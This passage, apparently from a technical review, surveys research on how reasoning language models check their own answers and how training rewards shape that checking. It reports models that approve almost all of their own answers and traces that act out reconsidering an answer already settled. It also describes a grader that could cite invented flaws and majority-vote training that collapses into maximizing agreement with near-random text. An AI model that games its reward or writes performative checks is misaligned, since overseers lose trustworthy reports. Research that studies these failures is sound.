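A written check could relate to an internal signal of error in three ways. It could use a signal that already exists, in which case the signal should appear before the word "wait", and changing it should change whether the model checks. It could produce the verdict, in which case there is no signal until the model has done the checking. Or it could describe a decision the model has already made, in which case the answer the model favors internally shouldn't change during the check. There is evidence for all three,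 nearly all of it from open models. Most of these models have 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and many learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's traces, not from RLVR.

### How a probe works

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer outputs a list of several thousand numbers, the activations. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to read one piece of information from them. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

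$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training the probe sets w and b but does not change the language model.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes on QwQ-32B, which learned through reinforcement learning, and on five models fine-tuned on R1's traces. They split each trace wherever a phrase such as "wait" or "double-check" opened a new line of reasoning. Another language model found the intermediate answer in each piece and compared it with the answer key. The probe learned to use the last layer's activations at the end of each piece to predict whether the intermediate answer was right.

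The usual score for a probe is the AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the AUC on new problems was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH and 0.67 on logic puzzles. Accuracy is less informative because a similar probe reached 79% on MATH, where approving every answer would have scored about 77%.

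The probes transferred unevenly. One trained on GSM8K scored 0.80 on MATH but only 0.56 on the logic puzzles. On AIME its AUC was 0.69, and its probabilities were off by about 25 percentage points on average. A probe that detected a general signal of correctness should do better, so these probes probably relied partly on cues that accompany right answers in one kind of problem.

Zhang and colleagues then cut off each MATH trace at the first answer that the probe gave a high enough probability. With a threshold of 0.9, accuracy stayed at 88.6% and the model used 19% fewer tokens. They conclude that the model encodes information about correctness but does not use it.

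### Why readable information may go unused

The probe is trained on labels from the answer key to find activation patterns that go with right answers. Those patterns can be present even if no later layer uses them. The activations also encode other information, such as how hard the problem is. Because the model makes more errors on hard problems, a probe that detects difficulty will predict errors well even if no part of the model has evaluated the answer.

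One remedy is to compare right and wrong attempts at the same problem, which holds difficulty constant. Another is to change the activations and see whether behavior changes. In steering, the most common method, researchers choose a direction v in the space of activations and add some multiple α of it while the model writes:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

If shifting the model's activations along a direction changes its behavior, and random shifts of the same size don't have the same effect, some later part of the model responds to that direction.

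In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) applied both remedies, mainly to chat models on MATH-500. For Qwen2.5-3B, a probe trained on 100 problems reached an AUC of 0.95 on 200 others. The model's stated confidence was much less informative, averaging 4.87 out of 5 for correct solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones.

The same-problem comparison gave weaker results. In three of four chat models, the probe rated wrong attempts as more suspect than right ones by 0.55 to 0.69 standard deviations, but in Qwen2.5-14B the gap was only 0.13. In the one reasoning model, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on R1's traces, the probe rated wrong attempts as slightly less suspect than right ones. That comparison covered just 14 problems, but the probe's AUC of 0.85 for this model may mostly reflect problem difficulty.

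Changing the activations didn't reliably help either. Subtracting the probe's "error" direction changed accuracy by −6 to +4 points. Replacing the 3-billion-parameter model's activations with those from a correct solution cut accuracy from 65% to 35%. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal".

The experiments don't fully support the conclusion. An internal error signal would make a model recheck its answer, but it wouldn't contain the right one. Subtracting the error direction would remove that signal, so if it has any effect, it should make the model correct itself less often. Testing this requires measuring whether the model reconsiders, whereas these experiments measured only accuracy. In one test on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, subtraction raised accuracy from 33% to 47%, though those percentages fit a sample of 15, in which the gain would be two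 more correct answers.

### A check that produces its verdict

Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, traced self-verification to particular parts of a model. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, the arithmetic game described earlier, with rewards for accuracy and format. The trained model labels every attempt in a consistent format. Asked to make 28 from 20, 14 and 40, it writes "(not 28)" after 40 + 14 − 20 = 34 and "(this works)" after 40 × 14 / 20 = 28. This consistency let the researchers examine the activations just before each verdict.

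The analysis focused on attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. When the model had found a solution, 33 of its 576 heads directed at least a tenth of their attention to the target number in the question. In a test on 300 puzzles the model had originally solved, switching off those 33 heads, or only three of them, made it reject almost all of its correct solutions and keep searching.

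This is the clearest case of a written check that actually tests the answer. The verdict depends on comparing the target with a number the model has just calculated, so the verdict can't exist before the attempt.

The 33 heads had much the same role in the base model, but the smaller set of three was less effective there. Lee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads. Verification was harder to disable in a 14-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on R1's traces. Even with 351 heads turned off, the model usually rejected a correct attempt but then recovered, as in "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works," so it evidently had another way to verify its answer. The small model's mechanism depends on having the target in the question, which is unusual outside Countdown.

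### Signals that come before "wait"

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for what triggers backtracking in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on R1's traces. They averaged the model's activations shortly before it changed course, then subtracted the average over its traces overall to get a direction. Positions 8 to 13 tokens before the change worked best, usually at the start of the previous sentence. Steering with this direction made the model write "wait" and "hmm" far more often, although the direction doesn't directly raise the probability of those words.

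The researchers then ran the base model over the same text and computed the direction from its activations. The two directions were similar (0.74 on a scale where 1 is identical and 0 is unrelated), and the base model's version was about as effective at making the reasoning model backtrack. Neither version made the base model backtrack. Fine-tuning seems to have taught the model to backtrack in response to an internal state that the base model already had.

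Nobody knows what that state represents in the base model. It is active through much of a trace, so its level poorly predicts when the model will backtrack. Random noise also made the model write "wait" more often, though the direction had a larger effect, so some "waits" may be a response to any disturbance.

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, started from a signal that is easier to interpret, the model's own confidence rating. Whenever one of three 32-billion-parameter models proposed an answer, they inserted the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and recorded the number to which the model gave the highest probability. They subtracted the average activations for low ratings from those for high ratings to get a confidence direction. They then added or subtracted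 this direction at the last token of a proposed answer and measured the probability that the next word would be one like "wait", "but" or "hmm". The table shows the change in that probability in percentage points.

| Model | Confidence raised | Confidence lowered |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B Think | −22 | +36 |
| Qwen3-32B | −22 | +42 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | −34 | +40 |

The effect lasted beyond one word. When the researchers kept steering after a proposed answer partway through a trace, raising confidence shortened the rest of the trace by 1,323 tokens on average and lowering it added 2,511, with little loss of accuracy. But raising confidence from the start reduced Olmo's accuracy on AIME 2026 from 80.8% to 75.8%, which suggests that some of the lost reconsideration had been useful.

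Cheng and colleagues also computed a commitment direction from the difference between final answers and earlier proposals. It controlled backtracking about as well as the confidence direction did but hardly changed stated confidence. In Olmo, stated confidence differed by 1.1 points on the ten-point scale between pushing up and pushing down, compared with 4.7 for the confidence direction. This is expected if confidence affects the decision to stop but not the other way around.

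Steering can show that a model responds to a direction without showing that the model normally relies on it. Without steering, activity along the confidence direction correlated with stopping in Olmo (0.49) and Qwen3 (0.64), both trained with RLVR. The correlation was zero in the model fine-tuned on R1's traces, but three models are too few to conclude that RLVR caused the difference. Models also sometimes stop despite low confidence, ending a trace with a line like "Given how much time I have spent, I think I will go with X".

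The timing of internal activity is separate evidence that an error signal appears before the model writes a correction. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines 146 episodes in which Llama-3.3-70B drifted off topic and then corrected itself. Internal features linked to self-correction were already active during the off-topic text, before phrases like "Wait, that's not right". Features linked to backtracking language became more active only as the correction approached, and peaked just after it began. However, drifting off topic is a different failure from an algebra mistake and may be easier to detect.

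### Repairs that never reach the trace

Models sometimes reach the right answer after an error without any written check. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the traces of four models. In the three fine-tuned on R1's traces, the error usually spread to the end of the trace. Yet in 55–78% of GSM8K cases, these models then gave the right final answer. They corrected the error in writing less than 6% of the time. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B, recovered in writing more often, in 43% of GSM8K cases and 82% of MATH-500 cases.

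The models may have solved the problem again when they wrote up the answer. Phan and colleagues tested this by hiding the question at that point, and silent repairs still occurred. But a trace often restates the question, so hiding the original may not remove the information needed to solve the problem again.

They then subtracted the average activations in normal runs from those in silently repaired runs to get what they call a critique vector. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K problems with planted errors, adding the vector raised accuracy from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%. Adding it also made the models better at finding mistakes in solutions they were given, with a gain of about 5 points on one benchmark.

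However, the models rarely recovered from their own mistakes. On unaltered GSM8K problems, only about 5–11% of traces with a wrong conclusion led to a right final answer (calculated from the published shares). Adding the critique vector on standard benchmarks changed accuracy by less than 4 points in 14 of 16 comparisons. The vector came from planted arithmetic errors, which may again be easier to detect than a model's own mistakes.

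Models that reason without writing any text can also revise their answers. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026), the main version of the model settled on one multiple-choice option for at least three internal steps and later switched to another in 32% of cases. About half of the switches ended on the right option. Writing may still help with revision in models that have learned to reason that way.

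### When the answer is already settled

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) compared activations with the written trace in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion). Probes used the activations from part of a trace to predict the model's final answer, right or wrong. Another language model was asked to predict the same answer from the text alone.

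On MMLU, where many questions only require recall, the probes could predict the final answer near the start, well before the text revealed it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1's probe and the text reader improved together, which is consistent with the written reasoning moving the model toward its answer.

In 215 of 522 R1 traces on MMLU, the probe's confidence in the final answer stayed at or above 90% throughout. In one of these traces, on a question about the meaning of "New World Order," R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's prediction never changed. Traces like this describe reconsidering an answer that the model has already settled on.

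According to the paper's summary, backtracking and similar moments appear "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief, but the measured difference is smaller. Reconsideration, backtracking or sudden realizations appeared in 2.0% of R1's steps in the steadily confident traces and 4.5% in the others. Harder questions could cause both the unsteady confidence and the extra reconsideration.

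The timing is also unclear. For R1 on MMLU, written reconsiderations were twice as common in the ten steps after a shift in the probe's prediction as at other times, but this pattern didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, written reconsiderations tended to come before the shift, which would be consistent with the text changing the model's belief. Boppana and colleagues found that the results depended heavily on how they defined a shift and how many steps they counted.

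Comparing models with and without "aha" language adds little on this point. In *Understanding Aha Moments*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) paired four "aha" models, fine-tuned on R1's traces, with ordinary chat models and tested them on logic and arithmetic puzzles. They interpret the low probability of sentences like "Hmm" as uncertainty, but a sentence can also be improbable because many others would fit equally well. They also report that the later layers of the "aha" models distinguish less clearly between easy and hard puzzles. However, the scores used to measure this distinction range from about −0.05 to 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, so neither kind of model separated the puzzles well at any reported layer.

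The experiments are easiest to reconcile if the role of a check depends on the problem. A model is more likely to start a check when its confidence is low, and the calculation it then writes can produce a verdict on the answer that wasn't already present in the model. On an easy question, the answer may already be settled, and the model writes the check only as a routine.

### Correctness, confidence or familiarity

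A signal that predicts errors could track whether the answer is correct, how confident the model is in it, or how familiar the problem looks. Models tend to be both confident and right about familiar problems, so the three are correlated except in unusual cases.

| Case | Correctness signal | Confidence signal | Familiarity signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar-looking trick question, confident wrong answer | Low | High | High |
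| New kind of problem, confident right answer | High | High | Low |
| New kind of problem, doubtful right answer | High | Low | Low |

Same-problem comparisons rule out familiarity with the question as the whole explanation, at least for the chat models in which Yuan and colleagues found a clear gap, but these comparisons don't separate correctness from confidence. The direction that Cheng and colleagues used is a confidence signal because they built it from the model's own ratings, not from an answer key. How a probe should be interpreted also depends on its labels. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) labels questions by whether any of several sampled answers is right, and warns that this doesn't show whether the model recognizes its own error.

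*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating the possibilities, although it used trivia questions with no reasoning trace. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 questions, always choosing the most probable next token, and then judged each answer. Among its wrong answers, the probability it had given the answer predicted which ones it would reject no better than chance (AUC 0.48). Its stated confidence was a better predictor (0.74), and a probe on its activations at the line break directly after the answer was the best (0.96).

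For short factual answers, the model already has an evaluation at that line break, before it reads the request to judge the answer. Its later verdict depends on this evaluation. After the information about the answer was corrupted, restoring the activations at the line break brought back the model's ability to detect errors.

That signal is mostly a form of confidence, and it is often mistaken. Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. But when the model changed a wrong answer, the probe predicted whether the new one would be right slightly better than chance (AUC 0.61), while the model's outward behavior didn't predict this at all. Kumaran and colleagues take this to mean that the activations carry some information about whether the model knows the right answer.

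A sharper test would train a probe on ordinary answers and try it on the cases in the table, especially confident errors. Researchers could then remove the signal and measure d′ and the criterion c, introduced earlier, for the model's written checks. If d′ fell, the model had been using the signal to tell wrong answers from right ones, whereas a change in c alone would mean the signal only affected how readily the model judges an answer wrong. The critique vector may affect both, since it helped Qwen3-4B find more errors but also made it more likely to reject solutions with no errors.

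## How does checking change when the reward changes?

Models rewarded only for right answers tend to approve whatever they write. Adding a reward for correctly judging their own answers makes small models much better at recognizing wrong ones in mathematics, although they solve only slightly more problems. Models can also improve for a while without an answer key, by treating their own most common answer as the right one. When that answer is wrong, this training makes them more likely to give it.

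Most of the evidence comes from Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. DeepSeek and Meituan have also rewarded self-verification in much larger models.

### When only the answer earns a reward

In *Trust, But Verify*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained three Qwen2.5 base models with ordinary zero-RL, then had each one grade its own solutions to five sets of mathematics problems. The 7-billion-parameter model went from solving 17.5% of the problems to 41.7%, but its grading accuracy fell from 50.5% to 46.6%. The two smaller models' grading accuracy improved, but only to 26.8% and 35.8%.

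Those scores look worse than guessing, probably because the models approved nearly everything, which keeps the share of correct verdicts close to the share of correct answers. After zero-RL, the smallest model got 24.0% of its answers and 26.8% of its verdicts right. The figures were 55.3% and 54.1% on MATH-500, and 2.1% and 5.0% on AIME. The larger models show the same pattern.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with proofs. When DeepSeek's researchers asked a model to write and assess a proof in the same response, it tended to rate the proof as correct even when a separate grading model easily found flaws.

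Answer-only rewards also don't guarantee that the reasoning matters. If a model has settled on an answer before it starts writing, no check in the trace will change that answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how often this happens. They cut a trace after each of its T tokens, forced the model to answer, and recorded the probability p_k that it gave to the answer it had originally reached. The causal importance of the reasoning is the average distance between these probabilities and the final one:

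$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) is 0 when two probabilities are equal and grows as the difference between them increases. Suppose a model answers 13. CIR is close to 0 if the model gives 13 a probability of 95% before writing anything and that probability doesn't change. CIR is high if the probability stays at 10% until the last line of algebra.

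Their other measure, sufficiency, tests whether a reader could follow the reasoning. After the answer is removed from the trace, GPT-4o-mini predicts it twice, once with the question and once without. The trace passes if the two predictions match. The test is lenient because a trace can skip steps and still pass.

When Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained with RLVR on 40 puzzle and reasoning tasks, causal importance fell on 19 of them and sufficiency fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. In a task about rearranging matrices, for example, accuracy could improve while the traces shrank to vague plans.

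On some tasks the model apparently didn't need to reason. The researchers trained a second copy to answer immediately, without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended up low, this copy did about as well as the reasoning model, averaging 5 points higher. On the other tasks, the reasoning model scored 18 points higher.

These results concern reasoning in general, and CIR is a harsh measure of checking. Once a model has reached the answer 13, a sound check that confirms it leaves the probability of 13 unchanged. The check adds tokens with a divergence near 0, which lowers the average. A check as long as the solution before it roughly halves the score. CIR could therefore fall because the reasoning became decorative or because the model confirmed its answers at greater length. The vague traces and the success of the copy without reasoning suggest that the reasoning became decorative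 on many of these tasks.

Two changes to the training helped. The first was to fine-tune the model before RLVR on 2, 8, 64 or 512 traces from OpenAI's o3-mini, with the final answers removed. The researchers tried this on eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero. With 64 or 512 traces, causal importance was about 0.4 after RLVR, compared with 0.05 without fine-tuning, and accuracy was also higher. The second change was to add a trace's causal importance or sufficiency score to its reward. Adding either score generally raised both measures and left accuracy about the same.

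### RISE: a reward for the verdict

Liu, Liang and colleagues also tested RISE, a method that trains a model to solve problems and grade its own solutions at the same time. One round of training goes as follows.

1. The model writes eight solutions to each of 1,024 problems.
2. The verifier scores each solution: 1 for a right answer in the required box, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the box, and −1 for an answer without a box.
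3. The program picks 128 of the solutions and puts each into a new prompt, along with the question and the scoring rules. The prompt asks the model to critique the solution and predict its score.
4. The model writes eight critiques of each solution. The verifier compares each predicted score with the actual one from step 2 and rewards a match with 1.
5. PPO updates the model on the solutions and critiques together.

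The method needs no labels beyond the answer key, because step 2 has already produced the correct verdicts. The grading prompts also always contain recent solutions from the model being trained. When the researchers instead used a fixed set of solutions from a finished zero-RL model, the trained model solved problems about as well but judged its own solutions much less accurately. Kumar and colleagues had seen something similar with SCoRe, where practice on old mistakes didn't teach a model to correct its new ones.

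*FABSVer* extends RISE by having the model write its solution and its verdict in a single response. Training took 51–71% as many GPU hours as RISE. The table compares both methods with zero-RL. The last column is calculated from the share of correct answers, assuming every answer was boxed.

| Model | Training | Right answers | Right verdicts | Right verdicts if it rejected everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
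| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Zero-RL | 24.0% | 26.8% | 76.0% |
| | RISE | 24.4% | 74.5% | 75.6% |
| | FABSVer | 26.6% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Zero-RL | 32.5% | 35.8% | 67.5% |
| | RISE | 33.5% | 74.3% | 66.5% |
| | FABSVer | 33.9% | 77.0% | 66.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Zero-RL | 41.7% | 46.6% | 58.3% |
| | RISE | 42.9% | 69.2% | 57.1% |
| | FABSVer | 44.1% | 73.7% | 55.9% |

The smallest model's jump from 26.8% to 74.5% is less impressive than it looks, because about three-quarters of its answers were wrong and rejecting all of them would have scored 75.6%. On AIME, where only 2.9% of its answers were right, rejecting everything would have scored about 97%, compared with 85% for RISE.

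The models did learn to tell right answers from wrong ones, though. The clearest evidence comes from MATH-500, where the smallest model solves about half of the problems. Marking every answer right, or every answer wrong, would have scored at most 54.6% there, while RISE scored 75.9%. In the larger models, RISE beat the better of these two strategies on MATH-500 by 17 and 9 points.

The verdicts were somewhat useful. Liu, Liang and colleagues sampled four answers and weighted each answer's vote by the model's own verdict on it. Compared with a plain majority vote, this raised accuracy by 1.9 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.2 points for the 3-billion-parameter model. If a model had rejected every answer, all the votes would have had equal weight and accuracy would not have improved.

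RISE had a modest effect on unprompted checking. The share of solutions containing a word such as "verify" or "recheck" rose by about one percentage point in the two larger models and hardly at all in the smallest. In the 7-billion-parameter model, solutions with such a word were 6.5 points more accurate than the corresponding zero-RL solutions. In one problem, the models had to find the smallest positive multiple of 30 whose digits are all 0 or 2. The zero-RL model answered 222 and tried to verify it by showing that it is divisible by 2 and 3, which doesn't establish that it is divisible by 30. The RISE model answered 2220 and checked that it is divisible by 10 and 3. This test is sufficient, but it confirmed an answer that was already right.

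### The reward sets the threshold for approval

The size of each reward affects how sure a model has to be before it approves an answer. FABSVer pays 1 for a right answer with a right verdict, 0.5 for a right answer that the model wrongly rejects, 0.25 for a wrong answer that it rejects, and nothing for a wrong answer that it approves. Suppose the model has written an answer that it believes is right with probability p. Its expected rewards are then

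$$\text{approve: } p \qquad\qquad \text{reject: } 0.5p + 0.25(1-p) = 0.25 + 0.25p$$

In FABSVer, approving an answer earns more expected reward than rejecting it whenever p, the probability that the answer is right, is above 1/3. RISE scores the verdict separately and treats wrongly approving and wrongly rejecting alike, so approving earns more only when p is above 1/2. If both models were well calibrated, the FABSVer model would approve an answer with a 40% chance of being right, and the RISE model would reject it. In signal detection terms, the best criterion differs between the two rewards, even for models with the same sensitivity.

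*FABSVer* also reports that, early in training, models of all three sizes called nearly all their answers correct. Their verdicts still became more accurate because more of their answers were correct. The models began to identify their own errors only once their answers were improving more slowly. For the two smaller models, the early habit may come partly from a brief warm-up on 5,000 correct responses, for which the right verdict is always "correct".

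### From solving to judging, and back

RISE and FABSVer train models to solve problems and judge their own solutions at the same time, so they can't show whether one skill helps the other. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* trains the skills separately. For each of three Qwen2.5 chat models, the researchers trained one copy only to solve problems and another only to judge its own solutions, using 1,000 steps of GRPO for each copy. Every batch for the judging copy contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so always giving the same verdict couldn't earn it more than half the rewards.

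The table gives average accuracy on six sets of problems, the average number of tokens per solution, and accuracy at judging solutions written by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Model | Trained to | Problems solved | Tokens | Right verdicts | Right verdicts before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Solve | 20.2% | 1,604 | 46.0% | 45.6% |
| | Judge | 21.7% | 1,227 | 62.3% | 45.6% |
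| 3B | Solve | 28.5% | 3,273 | 55.2% | 59.8% |
| | Judge | 29.5% | 1,936 | 65.7% | 59.8% |
| 7B | Solve | 38.9% | 4,458 | 68.8% | 64.5% |
| | Judge | 38.4% | 1,152 | 69.5% | 64.5% |

Training to solve problems didn't help the 1.5-billion-parameter model judge solutions, and it made the 3-billion-parameter model worse at it. The paper concludes that getting better at solving problems doesn't make a model better at judging solutions. But the largest model's verdicts improved by 4.4 points when it trained on solving, and by 5.0 when it trained on judging. With only three models, it is hard to know whether this exception is due to size or chance.

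The transfer from judging to solving is more surprising. Copies rewarded for judging solutions, but never for solving problems, solved about as many problems as copies rewarded only for solving, and their solutions were much shorter. When GPT-4.1 inserted mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems, the judging copy also recovered and reached the right answer much more often than the solving copy, which did only slightly better than the untrained model.

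One possible reason for the transfer is that judging a solution often involves solving the problem. A model shown x = 5 can solve the equation, get 13 and write "incorrect", and the reward then reinforces the algebra along with the verdict. If this accounts for most of the transfer, the model learned less about checking as a separate skill than the paper suggests. An experiment could test this by comparing problems that are easy to check but hard to solve with problems where checking and solving take similar work.

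The copies trained to solve problems may also have been a weak baseline. The 7-billion-parameter one scored 70.9% on MATH-500, while Liu, Liang and colleagues measured 73.8% for the same chat model before any such training. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because the two papers used different sampling settings and perhaps different prompts, but the training doesn't seem to have improved performance on that test much.

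Alternating between the two kinds of training worked best. The three models trained this way solved 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3% of the problems, 0.9 to 2.5 points more than with training on solving alone.

Meituan, some of whose researchers worked on that paper, used the idea in a 560-billion-parameter model. According to the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), whenever the model's progress stalls, training switches to a phase in which the model judges its own recent attempts, with an emphasis on difficult cases. The company reports faster training and better solutions but gives no separate measurements for this phase.

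### Rewarding a successful revision

Training can also reward the model's revised answer rather than its verdict on the first one. *ThinkTwice* (Jiao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) alternates between two GRPO steps. In the first, the model solves a batch of problems. In the second, it receives one of its own solutions to each problem, picked at random, with a general instruction to review and improve it. The prompt doesn't indicate whether the solution is right, and the reward depends only on the revised solution's final answer. Unlike SCoRe, the method gives no bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one.

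Before training, one round of revision raised Qwen3-4B's score on AIME problems from 29.2% to 45.3%, counting a problem as solved if at least one of four attempts was right. Revision raised the score from 39.1% to 48.9% after training with ordinary GRPO, and from 44.1% to 60.4% after training with ThinkTwice. Both methods improved the first attempts, but ordinary GRPO reduced the gain from revision from about 16 points to about 10, while ThinkTwice kept it at about 16.

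The ThinkTwice paper notes that revision often finishes a promising solution that the first attempt left incomplete, so some of that gain has little to do with finding errors. But the models also became less likely to turn right answers into wrong ones. In the second half of training, the share of right answers that ThinkTwice spoiled this way fell almost to zero, while ordinary GRPO spoiled more than five times as many as ThinkTwice did at its best checkpoint. ThinkTwice also fixed a larger share of wrong answers throughout training. Because solutions are often wrong early in training and mostly right later, the same reward first trains the model to correct errors and then to leave right answers unchanged.

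### DeepSeekMath-V2 and proofs without an answer key

A proof can't be graded against an answer key, so DeepSeek replaced the rule-based verifier with a trained one. Mathematical experts scored a sample of proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). DeepSeek then trained a language model to list a proof's problems and predict the experts' score s. The reward for predicting s′ was 1 − |s′ − s|.

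Under this reward, a grader could earn full marks on a flawed proof by giving it the right score but citing invented problems. The researchers therefore had experts rate the grader's analyses too, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the problems cited were real and justified the score. They multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier produced both averages, so they could partly reflect its biases rather than the quality of the analyses.

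DeepSeek then trained a proof writer, which has to follow each proof with an assessment in the same format as the grader's. Its reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

Here, s is the grader's score for the proof, s′ is the writer's score for its own proof, and m is the meta-verifier's rating of the writer's assessment. A response in the wrong format earns nothing. If the assessment is otherwise sound, a perfect proof with a perfect self-score earns 1, and a fatally flawed proof earns 0.24 if the writer rates it as fatally flawed and 0 if the writer rates it as perfect. Since reporting a flaw earns a much smaller reward than fixing it, the best strategy is to find and fix problems before finishing.

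The trained writer could rank its own work. Shao and colleagues ran 32 attempts at each of a set of problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The final grader rated the proofs that the writer scored highest as much better than the average attempt. However, the writer and the grader share much of their training, so they may miss the same errors. Experts also graded the model's best competition proofs, which is a more independent check. With a lot of computation, the model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition. The experts also found that when the model failed, it usually identified the real flaws in its proofs.

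As the proofs improved, the researchers also relied less on human labels. For each new proof, the system generated many analyses and used several meta-verifications to vote on whether each reported problem was real. If enough analyses with the lowest score were confirmed, the proof received that score. If no reported problem was confirmed, it received 1. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels completely replaced new human labels, and in spot checks they agreed well with the experts' judgments.

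### Rewarding agreement

Other methods train without outside labels from the start. *TTRL* (2025) trains a model directly on unlabeled test questions. The model answers each question many times, and the training program treats the most common answer as correct and gives a reward of 1 to each response that matches it. Intuitor (2025) rewards the model's confidence instead of agreement among its answers.

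Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, compared a majority-vote reward with ordinary training on an answer key. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and sampled 32 responses per problem. On two of the three training sets, the model did about as well on new problems with the majority-vote reward as with the key, roughly doubling its original accuracy. On the third and hardest, a set of 17,398 competition problems called DAPO, the majority-vote model matched the one trained with the key at first, but its performance peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the model trained with the key continued to improve.

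During the collapse, the reward rose sharply as accuracy fell. The model had learned to maximize agreement by giving nearly the same final answer to every question. The text before that answer became almost random, so there was no longer any reasoning to check. Longer training on one of the easier sets ended in a similar collapse.

Majority voting can also entrench errors on particular questions well before a collapse like that. Suppose a model answers the equation 3(x − 4) = 2x + 1 sixteen times. Seven responses expand the left side as 3x − 4 and get 5, four get the correct answer, 13, and the other five each give a different wrong answer, so the vote selects 5.

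| Final answer | Responses | Advantage with the answer key | Advantage with the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | −0.58 | +1.13 |
| 13 | 4 | +1.73 | −0.88 |
| Other | 5 | −0.58 | −0.88 |

GRPO now makes the wrong answer, 5, more likely and the right answer, 13, less likely. If each round of training doubles the odds of the rewarded answer, the share of responses giving 5 rises from 44% to 61%, 76%, 86%, 93% and 96% over five rounds, while the share giving 13 falls from 25% to under 2%. By then, about half of all groups of 16 responses are unanimous and the model learns nothing from them, so the error stays. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle, in which a popular wrong answer gains votes from one round to the next.

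The effect on checking is just as bad, because training on this question discourages good checks and encourages empty ones. A response that makes the slip, puts 5 back into the equation, gets two unequal sides and corrects the answer to 13 now has an advantage of −0.88 on every token, including the check's. A response that expands the bracket again, repeats the slip and writes "Yes, x = 5" has an advantage of +1.13.

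If the seven responses had given 13, the same process would have strengthened the right answer. On a single question, this training mostly turns the model's usual answer into its only answer. If each question affected only itself, the model would end up right only on questions where the majority was right to begin with. *TTRL* reports that training can exceed this limit, which is possible because questions with a right majority can teach methods that change the majority answer on other questions.

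Later methods try to make the vote more reliable. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only under strict conditions and also uses negative labels to rule out unlikely answers. It describes RESTRAIN, which spreads the credit over several answers and penalizes low-confidence responses. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a vote reduces dozens of responses to a single answer and discards the rest of the information. To prevent collapse, *Co-rewarding* (2025) uses a second view of the training data and separates the reward from the current version of the model, making it harder for the model to raise its reward by changing its own habits.

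These changes don't all address the same problem. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two sources of error in a vote. Suppose the correct answer is 13. If a model gives 13 in 40% of its responses and 5 in 35%, a vote over 16 responses may pick 5 by chance, and a larger sample would make that less likely. If the model gives 5 more often than 13, a larger sample makes the vote more likely to pick 5. They conclude that the second kind of error generally can't be identified without outside supervision, and their method deals only with the first.

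Other remedies reintroduce outside information. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* uses tools to overrule popular wrong answers. Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping before the collapse, but they use a small set of labeled questions to choose when to stop.

### Gains from random rewards

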